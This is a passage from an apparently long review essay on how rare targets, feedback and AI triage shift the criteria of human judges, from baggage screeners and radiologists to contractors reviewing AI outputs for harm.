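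The error rates of the group without the key also fit a criterion shift. False alarms fell from 0.70% at 50% prevalence to 0.22% and then 0.06% as prevalence fell. The average error rates give a d′ of about 3.7 at all three levels, while c rises from roughly 0.6 to 1.4. A judge who minimized errors would have raised c by 1.0, so these searchers shifted about three quarters as far. This estimate is rough because each level produced fewer than ten false alarms. If people who judge AI outputs also shift less than the ideal judge, their miss rates would rise less steeply than those in the signal detection table.

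Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers averaged less than three seconds per picture. The contractor reads for much longer, so she probably misses fewer faults by pressing the wrong key, but a button for changing her last answer would still be easy to add.

### Radiologists in the clinic and the laboratory

Fleck and Mitroff doubted that rarity was a problem in radiology, where radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image. They cited a 2003 laboratory study in which David Gur and colleagues varied the prevalence of several chest abnormalities, including nodules and rib fractures, and found no significant effect on radiologists' accuracy.

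Evans and colleagues studied this question in a working clinic. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 normal ones, all under fictitious names, into a hospital's screening workflow. This raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%. Fourteen radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognizing an inserted case as unusual. Nine months after the last case, six of them read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session of about three hours, knowing it was a study.

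Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic, but only 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory, where half the cases had cancer. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The false alarm rate rose from 20% in the clinic to 27% in the laboratory, though this difference was not significant. The pattern stayed the same when Evans and colleagues left out any case that a radiologist had seen in both settings.

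The two settings differed in more than prevalence. Recalling too many women in the laboratory did not inconvenience anyone, which might have loosened the criterion by itself. The error rates also give a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, so a change of criterion may not explain the whole difference. Evans and colleagues reply that readers should have been at least as motivated when they believed the patients were real. *The "laboratory" effect* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2008) gives them some support, because it found that radiologists performed better on average in the clinic than when they read the same mammograms in a laboratory. If that holds generally, the laboratory setting should have made Evans's readers perform worse.

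The null result from 2003 is also weaker evidence than it seems. Gur's team measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen diseased case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one. If a reader becomes more cautious about every case by the same amount, all the ratings fall but their order stays the same, so the area does not change. The measure can therefore show whether prevalence changes d′, but it cannot detect a change in criterion alone. According to Evans and colleagues, Gur's team reanalysed the data in 2008 and found that readers' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence in a way that fits a criterion shift.

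In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search* (2011), Reed, Ryan and colleagues showed 22 radiologists the same 30 chest images twice and changed only what they told the radiologists about the images. One group, for example, was told before one viewing that 9 images were abnormal and before the other that 15 were, when the true number was always 15. The radiologists' accuracy, measured by the area under the curve, did not change significantly. But they looked longer, and at more points, when they expected more abnormal images, so expectation alone seems to affect how thoroughly experts search.

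Wolfe reports similar prevalence effects in specialists who read cervical screening tests and, from a 2013 study, in newly trained airport screeners. He estimates that rarity may cause perhaps half of the errors in breast screening. This estimate is speculative because it extrapolates from 50 cancers that his team chose to be fairly subtle. But training clearly does not eliminate the effect, and Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference in how far professionals and novices shifted their criterion.

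### Rare kinds of target

A stream can contain many targets overall and still contain almost none of a particular kind. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, studied this with millions of trials from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players search luggage for forbidden items. The detection rate rose with the logarithm of an item's frequency, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of percentage points. This relation accounted for about 92% of the variation in detection.

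The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players look for 78 illegal items. Thirty of the items appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players found these only 27% of the time. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Some of the gap may arise because players have had little chance to learn what the rare items look like.

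The same would be true of a rare kind of harm, whichever cause matters more. In the flagged queue, 20% of outputs are harmful, so the contractor should be fairly ready to mark an output as harmful. But if nearly all the harmful ones are insults and threats, she may still overlook the one answer that gives a dangerous drug dose. A manager would not be able to spot this risk from the overall prevalence, which is the easiest figure to see.

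### Bursts of common targets

In the 2007 baggage study, Wolfe's group tried seven ways to reduce the effect, including slower responses and pairs of searchers. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts that only one improved the detection of rare targets. During a long run of bags with few targets and no feedback, the experimenters inserted a short burst in which half the bags contained a target and the screen showed searchers whether they had been right. Searchers then found more targets in the ordinary bags but also raised more false alarms, as expected if the burst had loosened their criterion. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* reports that the benefit lasts "at least for a while". Wolfe adds that there is some evidence from airport screeners that the method works outside the laboratory.

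Airports already do something similar with Threat Image Projection, software that adds a fictitious gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag and tells screeners it was not real as soon as they detect it. Gold items in a labelling queue work similarly when they come with feedback. Managers use both methods mainly to train people and check their performance, but both methods may also change how people search.

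Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, compared showing extra targets in a single burst with scattering them through the task. Their 102 students looked for a T among Ls, and 10% of ordinary displays contained a T. To a block of 250 ordinary trials they added 50 with feedback, either as one burst in which half the displays contained a T or as scattered probes that all contained one. Both versions raised detection in the ordinary trials by similar amounts, but they required a fifth more trials. False alarms stayed below 2.2%, but few people mistake an L for a T, however readily they report a target. Harm in AI outputs is more ambiguous, like the overlapping objects in a bag, so extra false alarms seem more likely when people look for it.

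The probes helped much less with targets they did not resemble. Becker and colleagues asked people to look for both a T and an O. When every probe contained the same letter, people got better at finding that letter but not the other. When 80% of the probes contained one letter and 20% the other, people got better at finding both, but improved more on the common one.

Eye tracking of 32 people suggested why probes helped. People found 76% of the targets with probes and 68% without them, but when no target was present, they looked at about as many items either way. With probes, they were more likely to look first at shapes that resembled the frequently probed letter. A final experiment suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, not from feedback alone.

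A developer could therefore use gold items to keep reviewers alert to rare harms, but would have to choose them carefully. If most of them are blatant insults, chosen because they are the easiest to agree on, they may do little to help reviewers detect subtly wrong medical advice. Inserted cases are also not always the best use of people's time. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that they did not improve sensitivity (d′) over having two people screen.

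## When do judges widen a category as its examples become rare?

If harmful outputs become rare, the contractor might let more of them pass, as baggage searchers do with rare weapons. Or she might start marking outputs as harmful that she used to accept. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) found this second pattern in seven experiments, reported in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*. They call the tendency to widen a category when its examples become rare "prevalence-induced concept change".

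Widening a category as its examples become rare is sometimes right. Levari and colleagues point out that a shopper who finds few yellow bananas should start to accept speckled ones as ripe, but a police officer who sees fewer violent crimes should not start to treat jaywalking as assault. A developer's definition of "harmful", like the definition of assault, is usually meant to stay fixed.

### Dots, faces and research proposals

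In the first experiment, 21 Harvard students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time for half a second each, and pressed a key to say whether each was blue. The colours ranged in small steps from very purple to very blue. At first, half the dots came from the blue half of the range. That share stayed the same for some students, but for the others it began to fall after dot 200, to 40%, then 28%, then 16%, and it stayed at 6% from dot 351 to the end. The students got no feedback on their answers.

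Students for whom the share of blue dots stayed the same judged each colour at the end much as they had at the beginning. Those who saw fewer blue dots began to call some purplish dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. This was a context effect, not a selection effect, because Levari and colleagues compared judgments of the same colours. A sudden drop in the share of blue dots from 50% to 6% had about the same effect as a gradual one. When they instead raised the share from 6% to 50%, the category shrank.

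Another 48 students judged whether 800 computer-generated faces were threatening. When threatening faces fell from 50% to 6% of those shown, students began to see a threat in faces they had previously judged harmless.

The last experiment is the closest to the contractor's work, because participants read text and judged whether it was acceptable. Levari and colleagues wrote short proposals for scientific studies, had 361 people rate how acceptable they were, and used the ratings to choose 273 and sort them into ethical, ambiguous and unethical. One ambiguous proposal was to give participants a plant that causes itching and tell them it was a remedy for itching. Then 84 students acted as an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 proposals at their own pace. Students who saw unethical proposals fall from a third of the total to about 4% became more likely to reject the ambiguous ones. The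 proposals averaged only 25 words, far shorter than most AI answers, but the experiment extends the effect beyond half-second glances at colours.

### Warnings, instructions and payment

Levari and colleagues also tried to prevent the shift. In one experiment, they told students in advance that blue dots would become less common, but the students still widened what they counted as blue.

In another study, with 91 students, they told some to try to give a dot the same answer if they saw it again. They gave others the same instruction and promised $10 to the five most consistent people in the study. A coefficient in the statistical model measures how strongly each group's judgments drifted compared with those of students who saw no decline. It was 22.0 for students with no instructions about consistency, 27.8 for those told to be consistent, and 15.3 for those who could also win money. So the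 instruction alone did not reduce the drift, and adding the bonus reduced it by perhaps a third. A larger or more certain reward might have reduced it further.

Most labelling guides tell people to apply the same standard throughout. These results suggest that this instruction alone would do little, perhaps because people can't tell that their standard has changed. A student who has looked at hundreds of purple dots has no earlier blue dot in view to compare with the current one.

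### Why the boundary moves

Levari's own explanation, published in 2022, is range-frequency theory, in which a judgment depends on an item's position between the extremes and its rank among the others. Suppose the dots' colours run from 0 (most purple) to 100 (most blue), and people give range and rank equal weight and call a dot blue when it falls in the upper half of their internal scale. When half the dots are blue, the boundary is at 50. When 6% are blue, a dot at 40 is still two fifths of the way along the range but now ranks above 75% of the dots, so the boundary moves down to about 35.

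The theory also suggests that including much stronger blues among the few remaining blue dots would counteract the effect, because every purplish dot would then lie lower in the range. On the same assumptions, stretching the top of the range from 100 to 200 would move the boundary back from 35 to 42, and stretching it to 300 would move it to 45. Levari tested this idea and found that extending the range of the rare category reduced or eliminated the effect, as Albrecht and Spektor (2025) recount in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*.

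A program that removes blatant violations does the reverse, because it makes harm rarer and also shortens the range. If the blue dots in the example became rare and also stopped at 60, the boundary would fall to about 28. A reviewer who sees only what such a program lets through, and gets no feedback, would therefore be likely to drift in this way.

Robert Wilson and colleagues instead proposed that the items and answers just before each judgment bias it. For instance, an ambiguous dot might look bluer after a very purple one, and this happens more often when most dots are purple. The researchers argued that these biases operate even when prevalence is constant. They measured the biases in people who saw a constant mix of dots, then used them to predict how far the category would widen when blue dots became rare. If this also works for AI outputs, a developer could measure these biases in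 reviewers' ordinary work and estimate how much a filter would affect their judgments before installing it.

Levari's test of the range gives some reason to prefer the first explanation, range-frequency theory. In the numbered example, the average colour falls from 50 to 28 when blue dots become rare. Stretching the range to 200 raises the average only to 31, because so few dots are blue. If people only contrasted each dot with the last one, stretching the range would undo about a seventh of the shift, whereas range-frequency theory predicts about half. But this comparison leaves out the influence of earlier answers, which is part of Wilson's account.

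*The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* reports two replications of the colour experiments. Range-frequency theory could predict the size and timing of the shift, but so could a theory in which people keep readjusting their criterion, so the colour experiments alone may not settle which is right. The abstract also says that when people judged how similar colours were without categorising them, their similarity judgments also changed if 90% of the colours came from one category. The mix may therefore affect how people perceive the colours as well as which label they choose, unlike with the dot patterns and exam scores that Mellers and Birnbaum studied.

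### Feedback and the direction of the shift

These results seem to contradict the low-prevalence effect, in which searchers become stricter about reporting a target as it becomes rare. Levari's students became looser. One possible reason for the difference is that searchers have to find a target among other objects, while the students judged one item at a time. But researchers had already found the low-prevalence effect with single items.

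In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) studied the role of feedback. People in laboratory search experiments usually learn after each trial whether they were right, but the students in Levari's earlier dot experiment did not. The team repeated the dot experiment online and analysed the answers of 51 people, who each judged 600 dots with feedback and 600 without. In both sets, the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% after the first 200 dots, without announcement.

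Lyu and colleagues found that when blue dots became rarer, people were more likely to call a given dot blue if they got no feedback, and less likely if they did. Their ability to tell the colours apart (d′) hardly changed either way, so the difference was mainly in their criterion for calling a dot blue. The researchers also varied the colours, the texture of the dots and the way people responded, but only feedback reversed the direction of the effect.

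They explain the reversal by what people are able to notice. Suppose the contractor has a d′ of 2 and a cutoff midway between typical harmless and typical harmful outputs. When half the outputs are harmful, she marks half of them, and her errors are split evenly between misses and false alarms. When only 10% are harmful and her cutoff stays the same, two things change:

- She marks only 23% of outputs. She can notice this without any feedback, and may suspect that she has become too lenient.
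- About nine in ten of her errors are false alarms. She can notice this only if someone tells her when she is wrong, and she may then decide that she has been too severe.

The first observation would push her to mark more outputs and the second to mark fewer. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people usually make these adjustments without thinking. The first adjustment resembles the rank part of range-frequency theory. With only two labels, a judge who used both equally often would keep marking half the outputs, however few were harmful.

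Feedback also told people where the experimenters had drawn the line between blue and not blue. Without it, each person could define blue differently, and boundaries varied more. But people with feedback still shifted their criterion, becoming so reluctant to answer "blue" that they rejected some of the bluest dots.

In a second experiment, 48 people decided whether shapes ranging from bumpy to rounded were "Boubas", a made-up name for the rounded kind. With feedback, they again became stricter when Boubas became rare. Without feedback, they became looser, but only if they had not already completed the set with feedback.

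### After the feedback stops

The exception in the shapes experiment is an example of carry-over. People who had worked with feedback and rare targets kept their strict criterion in the next set, although half the shapes were Boubas again and they no longer got feedback. The same happened with dots, where people started the second set with a stricter criterion for blue.

Wolfe (2022, *How one block of trials influences the next*) studied carry-over on a much larger scale, using an app on which people compete for cash prizes by labelling medical images. Over six days, 803 people from 78 countries made more than 300,000 judgments of whether a skin lesion was a melanoma or a harmless mole. Each block had 80 images, 20% or 50% of them melanomas, and people got feedback on either every image or none.

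People were stricter about calling a lesion a melanoma after a block with feedback and few melanomas, and looser after a block with feedback and many. Blocks without feedback had little effect on the next block. The carry-over was as strong in the second half of the next block as in the first, and Wolfe found no sign that it faded with time between blocks, even when more than a day passed. Wolfe compares the carry-over to education, since people seem to learn how readily they should report a melanoma.

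Companies often train new annotators on gold items with feedback, then give them real work with little or none. If carry-over works the same way with AI outputs, the share of harmful items in the training could influence the annotators' criterion long after they start work. Annotators trained on a set that is half harmful might mark outputs as harmful more readily than those trained on a set with very few harmful items. Wolfe tested carry-over only between very similar blocks, so it is much less certain that a short training course would influence months of work.

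### Does the reversal hold up?

Wolfe's experiment also tested whether feedback determines the direction of the shift. With feedback, people were clearly stricter when melanomas were rare. Without it, their average criterion moved from 0.34 to 0.31, a slight loosening that could easily be due to chance.

*Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) found similar results. Blast cells are abnormal white blood cells that are often a sign of leukaemia. The study compared 25 novices with 21 professionals, mostly medical technologists. Each person judged 360 cells with feedback and 360 without, and in each set the share of blast cells fell from 50% to 20% after the first 120. With feedback, both groups became stricter about calling a cell a blast, though the professionals changed less. Neither group changed significantly without feedback.

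Zhang, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *Hip fracture or not?*, asked medical staff to look for fractures in two sets of 50 X-rays, one with 80% fractures and one with 20%. Participants could get the correct answers only after finishing. Specialists who regularly diagnose hip fractures tended to be stricter with the low-prevalence set, while other doctors and medical students tended to be looser.

The table lists the average criterion in all these cases without feedback. Higher numbers mean a stricter criterion.

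| Judges | Prevalence | Criterion when targets were common | Criterion when targets were rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, app users | 50% or 20% | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Blood cells, novices without earlier feedback | 50%, then 20% | 0.04 | −0.09 |
| Blood cells, novices after a set with feedback | 50%, then 20% | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Blood cells, professionals without earlier feedback | 50%, then 20% | 0.37 | 0.31 |
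| Blood cells, professionals after a set with feedback | 50%, then 20% | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Hip X-rays, specialists | 80% or 20% | −0.07 | 0.05 |
| Hip X-rays, other medical staff | 80% or 20% | 0.00 | −0.11 |

None of these changes was statistically significant individually. Five of the seven were toward looser judgments, which might reflect a weak version of Levari's effect, but they are tiny compared with the average shift of about 1.8 that Caruso and colleagues found in the opposite direction. For the hip X-rays, the difference between the two groups' trends was only just significant, but that analysis treated people who completed both sets as different people, and the two sets contained mostly different fractures.

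The effect may be weaker for melanomas and blast cells partly because their prevalence fell less. The share of blue dots fell to 6% in Levari's study and 10% in Lyu's, but the share of melanomas and blast cells fell only to 20%. Wolfe also kept the share constant within each block, so participants did not see melanomas become rarer as they worked. Small samples cannot fully explain the weaker effect, because Wolfe had hundreds of participants.

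Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe suggest that the effect also depends on how clear the category is. "Blue" has no official boundary, whereas a cell either is a blast cell or is not, even if experts sometimes disagree. They cite three studies in which people judged, without feedback, whether two photographs showed the same person. One found that people became looser when the target was rare, one found a small effect in that direction, and one found no significant change. Fingerprint examiners became stricter only when they received feedback.

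On this view, how much a reviewer's standard drifts without feedback would depend on the kind of harm she is judging. If she is told to mark any answer that gives a wrong drug dose, she can look up the right dose, so her standard might be fairly stable. Judging whether an answer is disrespectful is more like judging whether a dot is blue, so her standard might drift more. These experiments haven't compared the two kinds of instruction, so this is an extrapolation from judgments of colours, cells and faces.

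### What judges already know

People can also learn that targets are rare without feedback. Radiologists rarely find out at once whether they were right, yet Evans and colleagues found that they missed far more cancers in the clinic than in the laboratory. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe think this is because radiologists know how uncommon cancer is in screening. They also describe an earlier study in which people who received no feedback, but learned the prevalence of blast cells at the start of each block, became stricter when blast cells were rare.

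The professionals in the newer blast-cell study seem to have brought such knowledge with them. Although half the cells were blasts, professionals who started without feedback had a criterion of 0.37, while novices who started without feedback were close to 0. The professionals may have used a standard suited to their usual work, where blast cells are presumably less common.

This is hard to reconcile with Levari's finding that students widened the category even when warned that blue dots would become rarer. One difference is that the warning included no figure, so students could not check how often they should be answering "blue". They also had no agreed standard of blueness. A developer who wants to counteract the drift might therefore do better to tell reviewers roughly what share of outputs is harmful than to warn them that harm will become rarer. But if the share is low, knowing it could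 also make reviewers miss more harmful outputs.

A direct test with visual search is partly consistent with Lyu's results. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Patrick Cox (2026) asked people to look for a T among Ls in blocks where 80% or 20% of displays contained a T. The 106 people who got feedback missed more targets at low prevalence and gave up sooner when there was no T. The 98 people who got no feedback showed no reliable change in misses or search time but raised more false alarms at low prevalence.

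Cox interprets the extra false alarms as concept change. But a looser criterion should also have reduced misses, and misses did not fall. False alarms can increase without a drop in misses if people become slightly worse at telling the letters apart, or if they loosen their criterion but also search less thoroughly. Cox's summary does not give the size of the changes, so it is hard to choose between these explanations. The experiment does support the conclusion that the usual increase in misses depends on feedback, even when the target is as clear as a letter T.

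People who get feedback on every item reliably become stricter when targets are rare, whether they judge dots, shapes, cells or skin lesions. People who get no feedback often don't become stricter, but only some of them become looser. In real labelling work, reviewers usually get feedback on a few gold items and none on the rest. Lyu and colleagues note that the effects of such partial feedback are unknown.

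### People who shift less, and a network that shifts the other way

The widening also varies between people and topics. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults* (Devine, Neumann and colleagues, 2020) found weaker effects in older people. In *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness*, people's idea of mental illness widened slightly as clear symptoms became rarer.

Judgments of body size are more disputed. In a 2022 experiment with 419 young women, participants became more likely to call a medium-sized body overweight as thin bodies became more common. Albrecht and Spektor contrast this with a later study in which young men did not shift in the same way, and argue that cultural ideals may influence which categories widen. But according to its title, the men's study found that changes in the prevalence of muscular bodies did bias men's judgments, so they may have shifted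 on a different quality.

The result for women is uncertain. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that repeats published psychology experiments, reran the study in 2024 with 201 women and found no significant effect. Its team blames the study's design, because few pictures showed bodies in the range where women were unsure, so the experiment needed more people than anyone had realised. That explains why the new study could miss a modest effect, but it probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the results. The original estimate was 3.85, while the new one was 0.53, with a margin of error that went up to only 1.43. The two studies used the same pictures and nearly the same analysis, so the original estimate may have been too high.

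Albrecht and Spektor also tested whether the effect would appear in a small neural network with a memory for recent inputs. They trained it to sort numbers between 0 and 1 as low or high. In one version, the training numbers were evenly spread at first, and then 90% came from the lower half. When they tested this network on mostly low numbers without further correction, it found only 61% of the high ones, but nearly every number it labelled high was high. It had become stricter about the rare category, unlike Levari's students, who became looser.

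They take this as evidence that people do more than learn from a sequence of examples. But the network had learned from correct labels, which makes it more like a person with feedback than like one of Levari's students. Such a person would also become stricter, and might stay that way after the feedback stopped. The network was far simpler than the language models that developers use as judges, but if a safety classifier trained for accuracy behaved the same way, it could pass more borderline outputs as harm became rare, while reviewers without feedback marked more of them as harmful.

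## Do experts read differently once AI has sorted their cases?

Long before hospitals used AI to sort scans, Egglin and Feinstein (1996), in *Context Bias*, tested whether the other X-rays in a set affect how radiologists read each one. They started with 24 X-rays of the lung arteries, 8 of which showed an embolus, a clot that blocks an artery. They then made two sets of 40 by adding 16 X-rays with emboli to these 24 for one set and 16 without emboli for the other. Emboli appeared in 60% of the first set and 20% of the second, and six radiologists read both.

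On the 24 shared films, the radiologists found 75% of the emboli when disease was common and 60% when it was rarer. The films and readers were the same, so this was a context effect. But with eight diseased films and six readers, the difference is about 7 readings out of 48, so its size is uncertain.

A looser criterion would explain the extra emboli but would not by itself raise the area under the ROC curve. That area rose too, so the radiologists apparently also got better at telling diseased films from healthy ones. Perhaps they searched more thoroughly, as the radiologists in Reed's chest study did when they expected more abnormal images.

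Few researchers followed this up. *Systematic review: bias in imaging studies* (2012) screened 11,247 abstracts and found 12 relevant studies. Only three investigated prevalence, and two of those kept it below the levels common in test sets. None tested whether concealing the prevalence from readers helps.

### A list that is half cancer

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) examined what might happen when AI puts the most suspicious mammograms in a separate list. The study used 758 mammograms from ordinary screening at a Swedish hospital, half of them from women diagnosed with cancer within two years. In Swedish screening, two radiologists read each mammogram, and if either flags it, two radiologists decide together whether to recall the woman for more tests. Three radiologists repeated this procedure on the 758 mammograms.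 Nobody told them how common cancer was, though two of the three had helped write the paper. Six weeks later they read the mammograms again, this time with an AI system's scores and marks on the images.

The last two columns give d′ and the criterion c, estimated from the published counts as if one judge had made each joint decision.

| Reading | Cancers found | Healthy women recalled | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
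| Original screening | 61% | 2% | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Half-cancer list, no AI | 81% | 33% | 1.3 | −0.2 |
| Half-cancer list, with AI | 75% | 14% | 1.8 | 0.2 |

(The original radiologists correctly cleared 373 of the 379 healthy women, or 98%. The abstract prints 323, which is a misprint.)

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think that the radiologists gradually realized how common cancer was and, without noticing, became readier to recall women. The direction of this change fits Evans and colleagues' finding that radiologists missed fewer cancers in the laboratory than in the clinic. But greater readiness to recall cannot explain the whole result. If d′ had stayed at 2.4, the radiologists could have found 81% of the cancers while recalling only 6% of the healthy women instead of 33%.

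The study radiologists likely had a lower d′ in part because they had less information. The original radiologists could look at earlier mammograms, biopsy history and any symptoms the woman had reported. A shadow that has looked the same for years is less worrying than a new one, but the study radiologists couldn't tell the two apart. They were also different people from the original readers, and their false alarms didn't send anyone for tests. Any of these differences might have raised the number of recalls even if cancer had been rare.

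With the AI's advice, the radiologists' estimated criterion moved more than a third of the way back to its original level. An earlier study had set the AI's threshold to match an average radiologist in ordinary screening, and at that threshold the AI flagged 69% of the cancers and 4% of the healthy women on this list. With AI, the radiologists recalled far fewer healthy women, but they also missed 39 cancers that they had found without it, and found only 16 that they had missed without it. The session with AI always came second, so practice or memory may have contributed to these changes.

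For real screening, Al-Bazzaz and colleagues predict that radiologists who read a high-risk list will find a larger share of its cancers and raise more false alarms. They expect the opposite on a low-risk list. They acknowledge that a 50% cancer rate is extreme even for a high-risk list, so any shift in practice would probably be smaller. The flagged queue in the earlier example, with 20% harmful outputs, is also less extreme.

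### A trial of the whole system

A much larger study might seem to contradict this prediction. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% with standard reading. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Cancers found between screenings were somewhat less common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, against 1.76), but that difference could be due to chance.

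The trial shows that the system worked well in practice, but not whether sorting changed the radiologists' standards, because the software both sorted the mammograms and supported the radiologists' decisions. It sent low- and intermediate-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes. Lund University explains that it supported decisions by marking suspicious findings in the image. The marks alone could have helped radiologists find more cancers. They could also have limited false alarms, as the AI scores did in Al-Bazzaz's study.

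The totals could also hide two shifts that cancel out. As an invented example, suppose 10,000 healthy women attend screening, and radiologists reading one mixed list recall 1.5% of them, or 150. AI then puts 1,000 of these women in a high-risk list and 9,000 in a low-risk list. If radiologists now recall 6% of the healthy women in the first list and 1% in the second, they still recall 60 + 90 = 150. The overall false-alarm rate is unchanged, although the radiologists have become more willing to recall women in the high-risk list and less willing to recall those in the low-risk list. The published totals cannot rule out such a pattern.

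An interim analysis of 80,033 women has the same limitation. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 2.2% of the women were recalled with AI and 2.0% without it, with a false-alarm rate of 1.5% in both groups. To isolate the radiologists' standards, researchers would have to put the same mammograms in sorted and unsorted lists without the marks, much as Egglin and Feinstein did with their films.

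The trial also differs from a triage filter for AI outputs because at least one radiologist still read each mammogram, including the easy ones. The contractor's filter removes the easy cases from her queue altogether.

Some screening systems let AI clear low-risk mammograms without a radiologist. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis, combines these with other ways of sorting cases by risk, including the Swedish trial's. Cancer detection stayed about the same and recalls fell by 11%. But the studies' thresholds were chosen to keep detection at its previous level. When AI clears some mammograms, selection alone would also lower recalls, even if radiologists judged every remaining case exactly as before, because they can't raise false alarms on mammograms they don't read.

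Researchers often estimate the benefits of sorting by applying a new rule to old readings. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues point out that several studies of risk categories did this with the original radiologists' decisions. Those radiologists had read the mammograms unsorted, so the estimates assume that sorting would not have changed their judgment. The RLTHF experiments have the same limitation.

### Telling people that the AI deferred

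The radiologists in these studies had to infer how common disease was from the cases they saw. A developer could instead tell the contractor that she was sent a pair because the AI was unsure about it. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested this kind of message with photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. The AI decided whether each photograph contained an animal, and deferred to people when its score fell in a range where it was less reliable than they were.

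The researchers showed 198 online participants 80 pictures that the AI had deferred, chosen so that the AI's best guess was right half the time. Each person saw 20 pictures with no message, 20 with a note that the AI had deferred, 20 with its guess, and 20 with both. The researchers did not tell participants that the AI had deferred on all 80.

People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% of the time when told only that the AI had deferred, a small but statistically significant gain. Seeing the AI's guess made them less accurate on average. On pictures where the guess was wrong, people who saw it without the note about deferral were right only 41.9% of the time, compared with about 51% in the other three conditions.

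Bondi and colleagues suggest that people concentrated harder when they knew a picture was difficult, but the researchers did not record how long people spent on each one. The note also appeared on only half the pictures, so it may have worked by making those pictures stand out. If every pair in the contractor's queue carried the same note, she might soon stop noticing it. The researchers doubt their exact results would hold for other tasks or for people with more expertise.

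Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, found a benefit from a different kind of disclosure, telling radiologists whether the first reader of a mammogram was an AI system or another radiologist. Four radiologists checked the first reader's annotations on mammograms from 220 women, and the screen showed who the first reader was for a random half of the cases. The radiologists corrected an error by the first reader in 19.1% of cases when they had this information and in 13.6% when they did not.

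They were also about twice as likely to correct an AI error as a human one. Sossavi and colleagues take this as a sign that they examined the AI's work more closely. But the source was hidden in half of these cases, so the AI's mistakes may simply have been easier to spot. In many of them, the AI had marked harmless calcium deposits as suspicious. The study also concerns checking someone else's answer, whereas the contractor usually starts with no answer.

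### When silence looks like a "no"

Telling people that the AI deferred can also change which errors they make. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, asked 259 clinicians to diagnose and treat hospital patients who were struggling to breathe. Each patient could have one or more of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease), or none of them. The AI scored each condition separately.

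Each clinician diagnosed three patients without AI, then six with it. One group saw all the AI's scores. For the other group, the screen replaced most of the misleading scores with the message "the model defers to you", but still showed the scores for the patient's other conditions. The researchers themselves chose which scores to hide, so they could study people's reactions without also testing how well an AI recognizes its own mistakes.

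The table covers only the 28 scores that the second group could not see. The AI was right on about 10% of them.

| | No AI | Misleading score shown | AI defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Conditions missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| False alarms | 27% | 43% | 21% |

With deferral, clinicians were almost as accurate overall as they had been without AI, but they missed more conditions and raised fewer false alarms. The average rates give a d′ of about 0.9 both without AI and with deferral, while c rises from about 0.2 to 0.4. The clinicians were as good as before at telling who had a condition, but they seem to have required more evidence before diagnosing it.

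Missed treatments rose significantly, by 35% relative to no AI, but the increase in missed diagnoses was not statistically significant. All the cases without AI came first, so fatigue or practice could have contributed to the difference. The clinicians also were not treating real patients, and Jabbour and colleagues note that the clinicians might have been more careful in a hospital.

One possible explanation is that clinicians took the AI's deferral to mean that the patient did not have the condition, although the team had tried to prevent this by making everyone in the deferral group confirm that they understood the message. Another explanation is that the conditions with a visible score came to mind more easily. Clinicians also rated cases as slightly harder when the AI deferred (1.27 on a four-point scale, against 1.17 without AI), and Jabbour and colleagues speculate that slower, more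 deliberate reasoning may have led to more mistakes. Bondi suggests almost the opposite, that knowing a case is hard makes people more accurate.

In the wildlife study, the AI deferred on the whole question, but in the hospital study it answered some questions about a patient and left others open, so a clinician could infer something from the ones it left open. A form for checking AI outputs could create the same problem. If the contractor has to check an answer for insults, privacy violations and medical errors, and the AI has already filled in only the first two, she may be less inclined to find a medical error than if the whole form were blank.

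She also learns little about the mix of items in her queue from knowing why one item arrived. A general notice that "the AI has removed the easy cases" might work no better than the warning Levari's students got about blue dots. Giving her the proportions of the mix might help more.

### Sending only the uncertain cases

An experiment on fact-checking gave people such a figure. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, updated August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky looked for the best way to divide work between people and an AI system. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and could search the web. The AI, GPT-4o without web access, estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers adjusted these probabilities so that, for example, about 70% of the statements with a probability of 0.7 were true.

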